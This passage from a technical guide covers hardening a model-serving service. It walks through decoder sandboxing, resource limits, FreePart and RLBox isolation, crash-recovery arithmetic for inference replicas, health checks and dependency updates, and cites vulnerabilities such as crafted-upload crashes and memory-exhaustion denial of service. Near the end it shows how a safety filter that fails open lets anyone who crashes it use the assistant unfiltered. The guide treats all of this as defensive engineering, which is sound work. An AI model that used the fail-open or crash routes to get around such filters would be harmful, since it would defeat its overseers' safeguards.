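A small separate checker carries a different risk because it may read a file differently from the decoder. If the file declares its width twice, for example, the checker may read one value and the decoder the other, so the decoder uses a width that was never checked. Stevens and colleagues' technique of opening each image with a second library first has the same drawback.

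The practical solution is to divide the checks between the main server and an isolated process. The main server counts the bytes and compares the first few with its list of formats, which doesn't require a parser. The isolated process checks the dimensions and everything after them, using the same library that will decode the picture.

### Decoding under limits

A timeout inside the Python program doesn't reliably stop a hung decoder. Python can act on a timer only when the interpreter regains control, and while a native library is looping, it never does. The limit has to come from outside, either from another process that kills the decoder or from Linux itself. Here is a small worker program for the bird service:

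```python
# decode_photo.py
import resource, sys
from PIL import Image

for kind, limit in [(resource.RLIMIT_AS, 2**30),
                    (resource.RLIMIT_CPU, 5),
                    (resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, 150_528)]:
    resource.setrlimit(kind, (limit, limit))

picture = Image.open(sys.stdin.buffer, formats=["JPEG", "PNG"])
if min(picture.size) < 32 or picture.width * picture.height > 50_000_000:
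    sys.exit(1)
small = picture.convert("RGB").resize((224, 224))
sys.stdout.buffer.write(small.tobytes())
```

The worker limits itself to 1 GiB of memory, five seconds of processor time and 150,528 bytes of output before it reads any of the upload. An unprivileged process can't raise these limits, even if an attacker has taken it over. The team should test these limits with the largest valid photographs it accepts. The sketch leaves out the step that turns sideways phone pictures upright.

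A sleeping process uses no processor time, so the program that starts the worker also needs a timeout based on elapsed time, say ten seconds. Pillow's maintainers point out that large pictures within the pixel limit can still keep a processor busy, especially during high-quality resizing.

These limits do nothing about memory corruption. An out-of-bounds write takes a fraction of a second and no extra memory.

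### The finished tensor

The last checks cost almost nothing, because they look at only 150,528 numbers:

```python
if tensor.shape != (1, 3, 224, 224) or tensor.dtype != np.float32:
    raise BadUpload
if not np.isfinite(tensor).all():
    raise BadUpload
```

The harness in the previous section used `assert` for this, but Python skips `assert` statements when it runs with optimisation turned on, so a live service should raise an exception explicitly.

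Checking the tensor's number type can reveal a missed preprocessing step. If the program doesn't rescale the pixels, the tensor holds whole numbers from 0 to 255 where the model expects small fractions. The model still runs because the shape is right, but its answers are useless.

Preprocessing can create NaN even from input that can't contain it, such as an 8-bit photograph. If the service divides each recording by its loudest value, a silent recording gives 0 ÷ 0, which is NaN. The NaN then spreads through the model's multiplications until every score is NaN. NumPy's function for finding the highest score then returns the first position in the list, so the service would assign every silent recording to the same species. OpenCV can check each layer's output for NaN when it runs a network, but this check is off by default.

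These checks matter more for the assistant because its embeddings come directly from users, and there they have to run after the sparse-tensor check. For photographs, they mainly catch mistakes in the team's own code. They can't detect a picture whose lower half is grey because the upload was cut off.

### Ways to contain a decoder

A malformed JPEG that passes every check can still trigger a flaw in the JPEG decoder. The consequences depend on what else the decoder can access.

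The team should run the decoder in a separate worker process with only the permissions it needs. Each process has its own memory, so an out-of-bounds write in the worker can't change the model or another user's scores. Linux's seccomp feature can limit the worker to a list of permitted system calls, which are requests to the kernel such as opening a file or a network connection. A decoder that has read its input and can't open connections has no easy way to send stolen data anywhere. Pillow's recommendations list a sandboxed process of this kind first. The resource limits in the worker above don't provide this sandboxing, so the team has to start the worker through a sandboxing tool, under a user account that can't read the model or the service's passwords.

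**A container or gVisor.** A container has its own files and network but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an intruder out. Many teams already run their whole service in one container. This protects the host, but a hijacked decoder inside the container can still read the model and every user's uploads, so the decoder needs its own container. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. This kernel is written mostly in Go, a memory-safe language. gVisor makes each system call slower, but a decoder makes few calls and spends most of its time computing, so it should slow down less than a program that opens thousands of small files.

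**WebAssembly and RLBox.** WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that confines a program to one block of memory. The team compiles the C decoder to WebAssembly, and any access outside the block fails, so the decoder can stay in the same process as the rest of the program. It can still corrupt its own data. In the usual 32-bit form the block can't exceed 4 GB, which also limits how much memory decompression can use.

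Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *The Road to Less Trusted Code*, describe how Firefox isolates library code with RLBox, a C++ framework that they built with Mozilla. They started with a library for shaping fonts and went on to media decoding and spell checking. They call the runtime overhead reasonable. In 2020 the Windows version of Firefox used RLBox but did not yet isolate the libraries, because the WebAssembly compiler didn't fully support Windows. RLBox is for C++ programs, so a Python service would benefit only if the maintainers of its image package adopted it. Otherwise, the service could call a WebAssembly decoder through a separate runtime.

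**Decoders in memory-safe languages.** A decoder written in Rust or Go checks array bounds as it runs, so an overlong row of pixels causes an error instead of an out-of-bounds write. This removes the flaw rather than containing it, and the service doesn't need a separate process to isolate the decoder. The guarantee doesn't cover code marked unsafe or C libraries that the decoder calls.

Memory safety also doesn't prevent hangs or decompression bombs. Python is memory-safe, but the missing limit on FITS data was in Pillow's Python code. So was an endless loop in the EPS reader, which accepted a negative byte count and kept moving backwards through the file. A decoder written in Rust therefore needs the same limits on memory and time as one written in C.

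Ghostscript shows the risk of relying on a parser's own protection. It has a built-in sandbox meant to keep documents from running commands. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* reported a flaw, CVE-2026-125396, that let crafted files escape this sandbox and run commands on servers. If Ghostscript runs inside a separate sandbox, an attacker who escapes the built-in one still has to get out of the second.

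### When the data must reach a GPU

All these methods work if the decoder runs on the main processor. The isolated process does not use the GPU. It passes on the pixels, and the trusted process that runs the model copies them to the GPU. For the bird service, the pixels take up 150,528 bytes per photograph.

The protection is weaker if the decoder uses the GPU, as some video services do for speed. The process that reads the untrusted file then needs access to the GPU driver, a large body of code that runs with the kernel's privileges. Programs use the driver mostly through one general-purpose system call, `ioctl`, which a simple list of permitted calls can only allow or block entirely. A container with GPU access exposes the same driver. gVisor can screen GPU calls, but it has to pass the permitted ones to the host's driver. Ordinary WebAssembly programs can't use Nvidia's CUDA libraries,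 and a decoder written in Rust still relies on Nvidia's compiled code to do the work.

A team that needs GPU decoding can still parse the container file and check the codec and dimensions in an isolated process first. This limits what reaches the GPU decoder but doesn't make the decoder itself safe. If the risk outweighs the benefit of GPU decoding, decoding on the CPU is the better choice.

### FreePart

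Separating one decoder by hand is simple, but many programs call dozens of library functions that could be flawed. Ahad, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreePart*, automated the separation for programs that use OpenCV, Caffe, PyTorch or TensorFlow. They first studied 56 popular programs and found the same sequence in all of them: load data, process it, then display or store the result. FreePart therefore sorts library functions into four groups by where they move data, and runs each group in its own process. For OMRChecker, a program that grades scanned multiple-choice tests, the groups were:

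| Process | What its functions do | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Read from a file or device into memory | 3 |
| Processing | Read from memory and write to memory | 75 |
| Displaying | Draw windows on the screen | 6 |
| Storing | Write from memory to a file or device | 2 |

The program's own code and data stay in a fifth process. When the program calls `imread` to open a picture, FreePart intercepts the call and sends it to the loading process. FreePart uses seccomp to restrict each process to the system calls that its functions need. For OpenCV, neither the loading process nor the one for processing can write to the disk or send data over the network. Once the program moves from loading to processing, FreePart makes the data created during loading read-only.

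The grading program, for example, stores the coordinates at which it looks for each answer. A student could submit a scan crafted to exploit a flaw in `imread` and shift those coordinates, so that the program reads every B as an A. FreePart prevents this by keeping the coordinates in a process that `imread` can't reach.

In tests on 23 programs, FreePart stopped all the attacks, which targeted 18 known vulnerabilities, although the paper's table of vulnerabilities lists only 16 identifiers. The programs still passed their own tests and took 3.68% longer to run on average. In one case study, a malformed picture crashed the whole program controlling a drone that follows an object with its camera, so the drone would fall. When the program ran with FreePart, only the loading process crashed, and the pilot could still land the drone.

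### Why isolating every function is so slow

It might seem safer to give every function its own process. Ahad and colleagues compared several arrangements on the grading program:

| Arrangement | Processes | Data moved between processes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory permissions only | 1 | None | 54.1 s |
| Whole library in one separate process | 2 | Almost none | 54.9 s |
| FreePart | 5 | 0.4 GB | 55.6 s |
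| Program's code and data divided up | 5 | 21.9 GB | 88.8 s |
| Every function in its own process | 87 | 42.7 GB | 121.8 s |

When each function ran in its own process, handling a single 1.7 MB image took 203 transfers totaling 355 MB. Each transfer averaged about 1.75 MB, or roughly one full copy of the image. A function that blurs the image receives a copy and sends back the result, which is then copied to the next function, and so on through the whole program.

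FreePart makes as many calls between processes as that arrangement but moves about a hundredth of the data. The 75 processing functions share one process, so a picture stays in its memory while one function after another works on it. The main program gets only a reference that records which process holds the picture and where. FreePart copies the picture only when a function in another process reads it, and it then copies directly from one process to the other. Without this delayed copying, the average overhead across the 23 programs was 9.7%.

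Finer divisions add more overhead even with delayed copying. Going from four groups to five at random increased the average overhead 1.4 times, because the split sometimes separated two drawing functions that the program constantly uses on the same picture.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to the bird team. Moving the whole library into a separate process added only 1.5% to the running time. The overhead was low because the library shared memory with the main program and all its functions ran in the same process. Sharing memory leaves the shared data exposed, and keeping the functions together means a flaw in one endangers the data of all the others. The bird service doesn't need to share memory, since it moves one small picture once.

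### What FreePart doesn't protect

An attacker who takes over one of FreePart's processes controls everything in it. On a server, the loading process can hold other users' uploads, and the processing one holds the model and the current results. FreePart also assumes that the kernel is sound, and it doesn't cover flaws in the program's own code.

A function can also end up in the wrong group, which may give it access to data it shouldn't have. The sorting relies partly on running the libraries' test cases, which covered between 80% and 92% of the functions in each library. Programmers who want FreePart to protect their own data structures have to describe them by hand, and every library upgrade requires a new analysis. The analysis took an average of one hour for each of the 23 programs.

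After a crash, FreePart doesn't restore the failed process's variables, because the attacker may have altered them. This can leave the processes with inconsistent program state. A multi-threaded program needs four extra processes for each thread, so a server with 32 threads would need 128 extra processes.

The test favoured FreePart. The researchers chose the vulnerabilities and wrote the attacks, most of them on OpenCV flaws from 2017 to 2019. They did assume a strong attacker who knew the exact memory addresses, but nobody outside the team tried to break FreePart. The test also used 23 desktop and research programs, so the 3.68% overhead may not hold for a server that handles hundreds of pictures a second.

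### Inference servers in 2026

FreePart is a research prototype of fewer than 4,000 lines of code. Inference servers divide their work among processes mainly for speed, and a separate process that keeps full permissions can contain a crash but not an intruder. The takeover flaw disclosed in February 2026 shows that vLLM did not confine its video decoder as FreePart would have.

Servers change quickly, and an operator can check the installed version directly. After sending the server a valid video, this command lists the processes that have loaded FFmpeg's decoder:

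```
grep -l libavcodec /proc/[0-9]*/maps
```

If one of those processes has also loaded `libcuda` or holds the service's passwords, the decoder isn't isolated from them. A value of 2 on the `Seccomp` line of `/proc/1234/status` means that process 1234 has a filter on its system calls, but container software often applies a permissive default filter that still allows network connections.

If an inference server doesn't isolate its decoder, operators can add isolation without changing the server. They can decode uploads in a small separate service, as the bird team does, and send the server newly encoded pictures of a fixed size. Each new picture contains only what the isolated decoder produced, so the server's own decoder never reads the uploaded file. Encoders can have flaws too, such as the overflow in Pillow's code for saving a compressed TIFF to memory, which was present from 2013 until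 the October release fixed it. The encoding should therefore also happen inside the isolated process, in a simple format.

### The isolated decoder's output is still untrusted

Isolating the process that loads an image doesn't make its output safe. An attacker who controls that process can alter the image before passing it on, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to sending the next process a crafted input.

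Before RLBox, Firefox's developers isolated the JPEG library and then tried to add checks by hand wherever the browser used its results. Firefox had trusted the library completely. If a hijacked library returned a false length or a pointer to the wrong place, the browser would copy the wrong memory on the attacker's behalf, which is called a confused deputy attack. One function that supplies data to the decoder needed seven kinds of change, and hundreds of functions used the library. The developers kept finding checks they had missed and eventually abandoned the attempt.

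RLBox uses the compiler to find missing checks. It marks every value from the isolated library as tainted. The program can add two tainted numbers, but it can't use one as an array index or to choose which code runs next until a validator, a short function written by the programmer, has approved it. Code that skips the validator doesn't compile. The first six libraries needed between 2 and 14 validators each, averaging two to four lines. A mistake in a validator is often a security flaw, but reviewers have only those few lines to read.

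Python has no such compiler check, so the bird team should make the output too simple to misuse. Its worker always returns exactly 150,528 bytes, with no header, dimensions or length field:

```python
SIZE = 224 * 224 * 3

def decode(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as upload, tempfile.TemporaryFile() as out:
        worker = subprocess.run(
            ["sandbox", "python", "decode_photo.py"],
            stdin=upload, stdout=out,
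            stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL, timeout=10)
        out.seek(0)
        pixels = out.read(SIZE + 1)
    if worker.returncode != 0 or len(pixels) != SIZE:
        raise BadUpload
    return np.frombuffer(pixels, np.uint8).reshape(224, 224, 3)
```

Here `sandbox` stands for whichever sandboxing tool the team uses. The server reads at most one byte more than it expects, so a hijacked worker can't fill the server's memory. Any byte sequence of the right length is a valid picture. The function discards the worker's error messages, because text from a decoder can disclose a memory address, as it did in vLLM. If the worker takes longer than ten seconds, Python kills it and raises a timeout error. The server should then reject the upload as it would any other bad input.

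Python's standard tools for sharing work between processes, such as `ProcessPoolExecutor`, would undo the isolation because they return results as pickle data. A hijacked worker could use that data to run code in the main process, as outside attackers could in LMCache.

A hijacked worker can still return a false picture, but this gains the attacker nothing if the worker handles only the attacker's own file, since anyone can upload a false picture. Starting Python and loading Pillow for every upload may take longer than decoding the photograph, however, so the team may prefer to keep workers running. An intruder in a long-lived worker can then read and replace every later picture the worker handles. Replacing each worker after 20 uploads spreads the startup time over 20 photographs and limits the intruder to at most 19 later pictures. For medical scans or identity documents, a fresh worker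 for every file is worth the delay.

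## Keeping the service running when a request can crash it

An isolated decoder protects the model from bad files, but some requests can still crash the engine, the process that holds and runs the model. Before version 0.20.0, a text-only prompt could crash vLLM's engine. According to the NixOS tracker, a user could type the markers that normally stand for a picture without sending a picture. vLLM then looked up the picture's dimensions in an empty table, and nothing caught the resulting error. The bird team therefore also has to plan for crashes it doesn't prevent.

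### Why a crash costs more than on an ordinary web server

When one process of an ordinary web service crashes, a few users see an error, and a new process usually takes over within seconds. An inference server runs the model on many users' requests together, in a batch, because a single request would leave most of the GPU idle. If the batch holds 40 requests, a crash interrupts all 40.

They also lose the work done so far, because the KV cache disappears with the process. Another worker then has to process each interrupted request from the beginning, as described in *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in model serving. Users whose requests weren't interrupted wait behind this extra traffic. For long inputs, the lost cache can exceed 300 GB, according to *GhostServe* (2026). If a model is split across several GPUs, *FailSafe* (2025) reports that a failure on one can stop them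 all.

The replacement process then has to start up. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, and Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured how long this takes:

| Parameters in the model | Startup time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57 s | Kim and colleagues |
| 7 billion | 74 s | Kim and colleagues |
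| 14 billion | 85 s | Kim and colleagues |
| Under 10 billion | About 50 s | Yuan and colleagues |
| About 70 billion | About 160 s | Yuan and colleagues |
| Over 400 billion | About 300 s | Yuan and colleagues |

Recovery can take longer than the table suggests. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) gives a figure of up to 10 minutes, during which the affected service doesn't respond. By comparison, a model that is already running produces the first word of an answer in less than a second.

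The two teams got different results for what takes the time. Kim and colleagues found that, for the model with 7 billion parameters, loading the weights took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds and compiling the model took 24.4. In Yuan and colleagues' test of a model with 30 billion parameters, building it and loading its weights took 58 of 107 seconds. Loading time grows in proportion to model size, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026). Yuan and colleagues had also saved the compiled code in advance.

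A team with a small model can therefore start its server much faster by keeping the compiled code, which saved 27 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter model. vLLM stores this code in a directory on the local disk, so a new container has to compile again unless the team puts that directory on persistent storage. Both teams started their servers without the weights in memory. If a process restarts on the same machine after a crash, the weights may still be in memory, which would let it start faster.

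### Eight replicas and one bad request

Suppose the bird assistant now accepts photographs, and its server decodes them inside the engine process. The service has eight replicas, separate copies of the engine that each have their own GPUs and take four minutes to reload after a crash. A load balancer distributes requests among the replicas and, when one fails, sends its interrupted requests to another.

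Returning interrupted requests to the queue after a crash is common practice, and *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes recovery this way. It works well if a machine lost power, because the requests had nothing to do with the failure. If a request caused the crash, the load balancer sends that request to the next replica, which also crashes.

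Suppose a user uploads a picture that crashes the engine, and the load balancer retries it up to seven times, each time on a fresh replica. The original attempt and seven retries crash all eight replicas within seconds, and the service is down for four minutes while they reload. If another such picture arrives every 30 seconds, the replicas crash again within 30 seconds of each reload, so the service is down at least about 89% of the time.

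For a steady stream of bad requests, a simple formula gives the average number of replicas that are down, up to the number that exist:

crashes per request × reload time ÷ time between requests

The next table changes one part of the design at a time and leaves the rest as it was, including the seven retries except where the table removes them:

| Design | After one bad request | With one every 30 seconds |
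|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 down | All down about 89% of the time or more |
| No retry after a crash | 1 of 8 down | All 8 down after 3.5 minutes |
| Decoding outside the engine | None down | None down |
| Quarantine after two crashes | 2 of 8 down | 2 down for four minutes if the file stays the same, all 8 down after 90 seconds if it changes |
| Four spare replicas | 8 of 12 down | All 12 down after 30 seconds |

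Without retries, an accidentally malformed file crashes one replica instead of eight. But the formula gives 1 × 240 ÷ 30 = 8, so an attacker can still stop the whole service by sending one bad request every 30 seconds, which takes almost no effort. The 39 other people in the batch also get an error instead of a late answer. The load balancer can still retry after failures with a confirmed cause outside the request, such as a machine losing its network connection.

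Losing a few replicas can overload the rest. If eight replicas normally run at 80% of capacity, losing one raises the load on the others to 91%. Losing two would raise it to 107%, so the queue would grow until a replica returned.

Moving the decoder out of the engine helps most, because a bad picture then stops only a small worker process that restarts in a second or two. It doesn't help with flaws elsewhere, such as the one that let a text-only prompt crash vLLM. Some of those flaws cause ordinary Python exceptions, which the server can catch. The advisory in OSV (2026) for the one-pixel picture that used to stop vLLM includes code that logs the error and reports an invalid image.

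Quarantine means refusing an input that has already caused crashes. The engine can't record what crashed it, so the program in front of it must save a fingerprint of each input before passing it on, then delete the fingerprint when the request finishes. After a crash, the remaining fingerprints belong to the 40 requests in the batch. Refusing all of them would block 39 harmless requests, so the team refuses an input only after it appears in a second crash. The 40 requests must be retried separately, or all of them will be in the second crash too. Quarantine stops an impatient user or a badly written app from sending the same broken file repeatedly, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can change one byte to get a new fingerprint.

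Spare replicas are the most expensive choice. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* notes that operators routinely keep spare GPUs to cover recovery times of several minutes. This makes sense for hardware failures, but if an attacker sends a bad request every 30 seconds, a service without retries needs eight spares to keep eight replicas running, and 16 if the requests come every 15 seconds.

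Faster reloading helps against any kind of crash. If a replica reloads in one minute and there are no retries, the same attack keeps an average of only two of the eight down. Kim and colleagues' experimental system starts models in 11 to 21 seconds, which would reduce that average to less than one. It is this fast partly because its servers read weights and compiled code from a shared pool of memory, which the researchers emulated.

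Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, waits longer and longer before it restarts a program that keeps crashing, traditionally up to five minutes. With the four-minute reload, each crash can then take a replica down for nine minutes, so one bad request every 68 seconds is enough to keep all eight replicas down.

### Telling a crash from a hang or exhausted memory

vLLM's release notes for version 0.25.0 include a fix for each kind of failure. Some requests for structured output could crash the engine, sound containing NaN could cause an endless loop, and certain images could use up the memory. Operators see these failures in different ways:

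| Failure | Health check | Logs | Waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Fails within seconds | A Python error or a memory fault, then startup messages | Interrupted requests fail at once, and others wait longer during the reload |
| Hang | A port check passes, but a test request times out | Requests start and none finish | Rise until users' apps give up |
| Slow memory exhaustion | Passes until the end | Often nothing unusual until the system kills the process | Normal or slowly rising, then as in a crash |

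When Linux kills a process for lack of memory, the process can't write a final message to its own log. The container usually reports exit code 137, but that code only means that something killed the process by force. To find out whether memory was the cause, the team needs to check the kernel's log, where Linux records the kill.

The simplest health check tries to open a connection to the server's network port. It misses a hang because the operating system accepts the connection without involving the program. With vLLM, a check that waits for a reply from the server can also miss a hang. Kim and colleagues explain that vLLM runs as two processes, a front end that receives requests and an engine core that runs the model. The front end may answer normally while the engine core is stuck.

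A better check asks the model to do a small piece of work:

```
curl --fail --silent --max-time 10 http://localhost:8000/v1/completions \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -d '{"model": "birds", "prompt": "Name a bird:", "max_tokens": 1}'
```

One health check sends a text prompt, asks for a single token, and fails if none arrives within ten seconds. For a photo classifier, the team can send a stored picture of a kingfisher and check that the answer is "kingfisher", which also catches some wrong output. Neither check exercises every part of the service. A text prompt won't reveal a stuck audio decoder, for example, so each upload path needs its own check.

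A stricter check can itself cause an outage. If heavy use of the assistant makes every request wait 12 seconds, the check fails on all eight replicas even though they are healthy, and restarting them turns the overload into a complete outage. A failed check should therefore only stop new traffic to that replica, and only while enough others are available. A restart should require stronger evidence, such as a full minute in which requests were waiting and the engine produced no tokens. The restart rule also has to allow for startup, because a model that takes four minutes to load will never finish if the system restarts any replica that hasn't answered within two.

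Waiting times also need an alarm, because the attacker in GRIEF slowed everyone else down more than a thousandfold without crashing anything. When memory runs out slowly, the trend in memory use gives the earliest warning. If memory use grows by 2 GB an hour and 64 GB is free, the team has about 32 hours to find the cause or restart the replicas one at a time.

An attacker may be much faster than that. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy* (2026) reports a flaw in another inference server (CVE-2026-137657, CVSS score 7.5) that lets anyone who can reach its proxy exhaust the memory without logging in.

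The monitoring can also fail. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, describes CVE-2026-47483, a flaw in Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which publishes measurements from GPUs. Hundreds of GPU servers were exposed to it. Missing measurements should also set off an alarm, because a graph with no new data can be mistaken for low activity.

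### CVE-2026-116177, a memory limit that one model changed for the whole server

*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that vLLM's image-preparation code for Nvidia's Nemotron-VL models set Pillow's pixel limit for the whole process when it started. Users could then send images that used unlimited memory. At Pillow's four bytes per pixel, ten images of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels would need 100 GB.

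The flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.25.0. An attacker can exploit it without logging in, and it has a CVSS score of 7.5. Ferris thinks the score understates the trouble it can cause, because vLLM usually runs on expensive GPU machines, where a forced restart is more disruptive than on a web server. But a server that never loads the Nemotron code should keep Pillow's normal limit.

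vLLM's own advisory is GHSA-mm38-5g96-7j6x. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had patched the flaw that week, but version 0.25.0 had been out since July. Its release notes list a fix for images that exhaust memory when decompressed, with no CVE number. This is probably the same repair. If so, teams that upgraded in July had the fix about three months before the CVE was reported, while those who waited for their scanner remained exposed.

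Operators who can't upgrade should require a login and restrict who may send pictures, as Ferris recommends. They can also check each picture's declared dimensions in their own isolated decoder before it reaches vLLM. A memory limit on the container keeps other programs on the machine from running out of memory, though the server itself can still crash.

### How often this happens

There is little public evidence that attackers have taken down model servers with malformed requests. Advisories show only that such attacks are possible. For example, NixOS lists a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0 with a public exploit that "might be used", but the entry doesn't report an attack. When it was written, vLLM's developers hadn't yet accepted the fix.

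Outages from other causes are better documented. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 serious incidents in language model serving. *GhostServe*, which attributes the study to Microsoft, reports that about 60% of the failures arose in the inference engine, including crashes, memory leaks and KV cache errors. Another study of Microsoft's services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the main cause. The findings may differ because the studies covered different services or defined "engine" and "infrastructure" differently.

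Neither result shows how many outages began with a bad request. The study of 156 incidents classified them as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine or operations. An attack that crashed the engine would probably count as an engine failure. Operators may also fail to recognise such an attack, because it looks the same in the logs as an ordinary bug.

The bird team can at least collect its own evidence. For every crash, it should save the fingerprints and senders of the requests in progress, the software version and the exit code. If one sender's requests appear in five crashes in a day, the team should examine those requests, whether or not the sender meant any harm.

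### What to do while the model is down

The service can refuse requests, queue them or give a simpler answer. The easiest option is to refuse, with the server immediately returning an error and a time to retry. That time should be different for each app. If 6,000 apps all retry after one minute, the first replica to come back gets 6,000 requests at once. If the retries are spread evenly over two minutes, they arrive at 50 per second.

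A queue keeps requests until the model is running again, but it can prolong the disruption. At 20 requests per second, a four-minute outage leaves 4,800 requests waiting. If the restored service can handle 25 per second, it clears the backlog at only five per second, which takes 16 minutes. By then many of the users have left. The server should discard requests that have waited too long, and use long queues only for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing the previous night's pictures from a wildlife camera. The queue also has to limit how many times it delivers each request, or it will redeliver the request that caused the crash to the first replica that restarts.

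The assistant could pass photographs to the old bird classifier, which names the species but can't answer questions. The page should tell users that the service is reduced. The classifier needs enough capacity for all the traffic, and it mustn't open the picture with the same unprotected decoder, or the same file will crash it too. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, as with medical scans, the service should send the case to a person instead of a weaker model.

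Fallbacks are more dangerous when the part that fails is a safety filter. Many assistants have a second model that checks requests or answers for harmful content, and a programmer who wants to keep the service running might write this:

```python
try:
    allowed = safety_filter(request)
except FilterUnavailable:
    allowed = True
```

The last line makes the filter fail open, so everything passes when the filter is down. Anyone who can crash the filter or slow it until it times out can use the assistant without it. The flaw's CVSS score may count only the loss of availability, although in this service the flaw also removes a safeguard.

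Changing `True` to `False` makes the filter fail closed, so the assistant stops whenever the filter fails. The filter therefore needs the same isolation, health checks and spare capacity as the main model. While the filter is down, the bird team can still offer a few prewritten answers, since these don't need filtering.

If a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards fails, the service can save the conversations for later review and keep answering questions, but it should suspend irreversible actions, such as sending emails. The team should test how the service handles these failures before they happen, by stopping the filter on a test copy of the service and sending a request that the filter would normally block.

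## Updating libraries without breaking the deployment

Isolation and spare capacity limit the harm a flaw can do, but the flaw remains until the team installs a fixed version of the library. The new version can stop the model from loading, change its answers, or need a newer GPU driver than the machines have. The bird team has to choose between a version with a known flaw and one that has never run in its service.

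Failed updates are probably more common than attacks. Developers have publicly described hundreds of version conflicts in machine learning software, while there is little public evidence of attackers taking down model servers with malformed files. Failed updates also raise the risk of attack, because a team that has had one tends to postpone the next update. The longer the team waits, the more has changed when it finally updates.

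### How a fix reaches a running service

A fix to a native library protects the bird service only after the maintainers of the Python package bundle the fixed library, the developers of any inference server that uses the package accept the new version, and the team rebuilds its container image and restarts the service. Scanners may miss the flaw during the first of these steps because developers can fix a flaw in public code before NVD lists it. Lai and colleagues write that verification for NVD normally takes weeks or months. In the meantime, anyone who reads the code changes can find the flaw.

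Pillow quickly adopted the fix for the 2023 flaw in libwebp. Its maintainers put libwebp 1.3.2, which contained the fix, into their packages on 15 September, according to Pillow's *10.0.1 (2023-09-15)* (2023). OSV's *PYSEC-2023-175* (2023), the entry that let scanners match the flaw to Pillow, followed on 20 September. A team that waited for its scanner therefore lost five days while attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

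The fix can also go to the wrong copy of a library. The developers of the chat server Synapse first dealt with libwebp as an operating system package. They then discovered that Pillow bundled its own copy, so they issued another security release that required Pillow 10.0.1.

The FFmpeg flaw behind the vLLM takeover took much longer. GCVE (2025) lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected, but OpenCV couldn't simply switch to 8.0, because FFmpeg's developers had removed a function that OpenCV called when it closed a video. Smorkalov (2025), in *FFmpeg 8.0 support*, had adapted OpenCV's code 20 days before the disclosure. The change still wasn't in any release on 26 December, as Li (2025), in *[Bug 291933] graphics/opencv*, noted when OpenCV failed to build on the operating system FreeBSD. Li copied the unreleased change into FreeBSD's version within three hours. Users of the Python package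 waited longer:

| Step | Date | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg flaw disclosed | 9 September 2025 | 0 |
| opencv-python's build instructions switch to FFmpeg 8.0.1 | 6 January 2026 | 119 |
| First OpenCV 4.13 package | 15 January 2026 | 128 |
| vLLM discloses that the flaw allows a takeover | 2 February 2026 | 146 |
| Next OpenCV package, still with FFmpeg 5.1 | 3 February 2026 | 147 |

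Fedora, a Linux distribution, lists the flaw as fixed in its package of FFmpeg 7.1.2, so its users didn't need to move to version 8.0. But this smaller update wasn't quick for everyone either. Fedora also supplies extra packages for Red Hat's enterprise systems. Suckevicz (2025) opened a ticket for release 9 of those systems, *CVE-2025-9951 ffmpeg*, and it was still marked as new on 22 May 2026, more than eight months later.

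The same kind of break happened again in 2026, when FFmpeg 9 removed another part of its interface that OpenCV 4.13 used. Aadhu23 (2026), in *videoio*, wrote a patch in July that OpenCV had not accepted by early August. Each major version of FFmpeg can therefore delay security fixes for everyone who gets FFmpeg through OpenCV.

The bird team controls only the last two steps. If it checks for new versions every Monday, it learns of a fix three and a half days after release on average. That adds little to a delay of 147 days, but for a flaw like libwebp's it may be the longest wait in the process. The team can avoid most of this wait by subscribing to the release announcements of the few libraries that read uploads.

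### Where version conflicts come from

Huang and colleagues sorted their 446 dependency bugs by cause. In 312 of them (70.0%), somebody had installed a version that didn't work with another component. Another 53 came from a bug in one particular version, and 37 from an installation that was incomplete or had the wrong path. The researchers also recorded when each bug entered the system and when someone noticed it:

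| Stage | Bugs introduced | Bugs noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the environment | 405 | 168 |
| Development | 0 | 231 |
| Deployment | 9 | 14 |
| Maintenance | 10 | 11 |
| Unknown | 22 | 22 |

More than half of the bugs appeared only when developers ran their own code in an environment that had seemed fully set up. A successful installation is therefore weak evidence that an update works. The numbers for deployment are low probably because the bugs were collected from Stack Overflow, where people mostly ask about setting up and writing programs.

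The component that reports an error is often not the one that caused it. The driver layer, which includes Nvidia's CUDA and its neural network library cuDNN, was the source of 21.1% of the bugs, but only 3.1% of all bugs appeared there. Sixty bugs that began in CUDA or cuDNN appeared as errors in TensorFlow. The person asking for help suggested which component was the cause in only 74 of the 446 cases.

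Most of the bugs produced an error message. Twenty ended the program without a useful message, and in 23 the program kept running but behaved abnormally, for example with an unexpected accuracy score. An operator could easily miss this last kind of bug after an update.

Upgrading a component fixed 188 of the bugs, and downgrading one fixed 122. One developer hit a bug that existed only in TensorFlow 1.5 and could fix it by upgrading to 1.6 or downgrading to 1.4. Either fix is fine on a researcher's own computer, but in a public service the downgrade may restore a flaw that attackers know about. The study's data are from 2021 or earlier, and almost half of the bugs showed up in TensorFlow, so its percentages may not hold for current inference servers.

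### The NumPy 2.0 break

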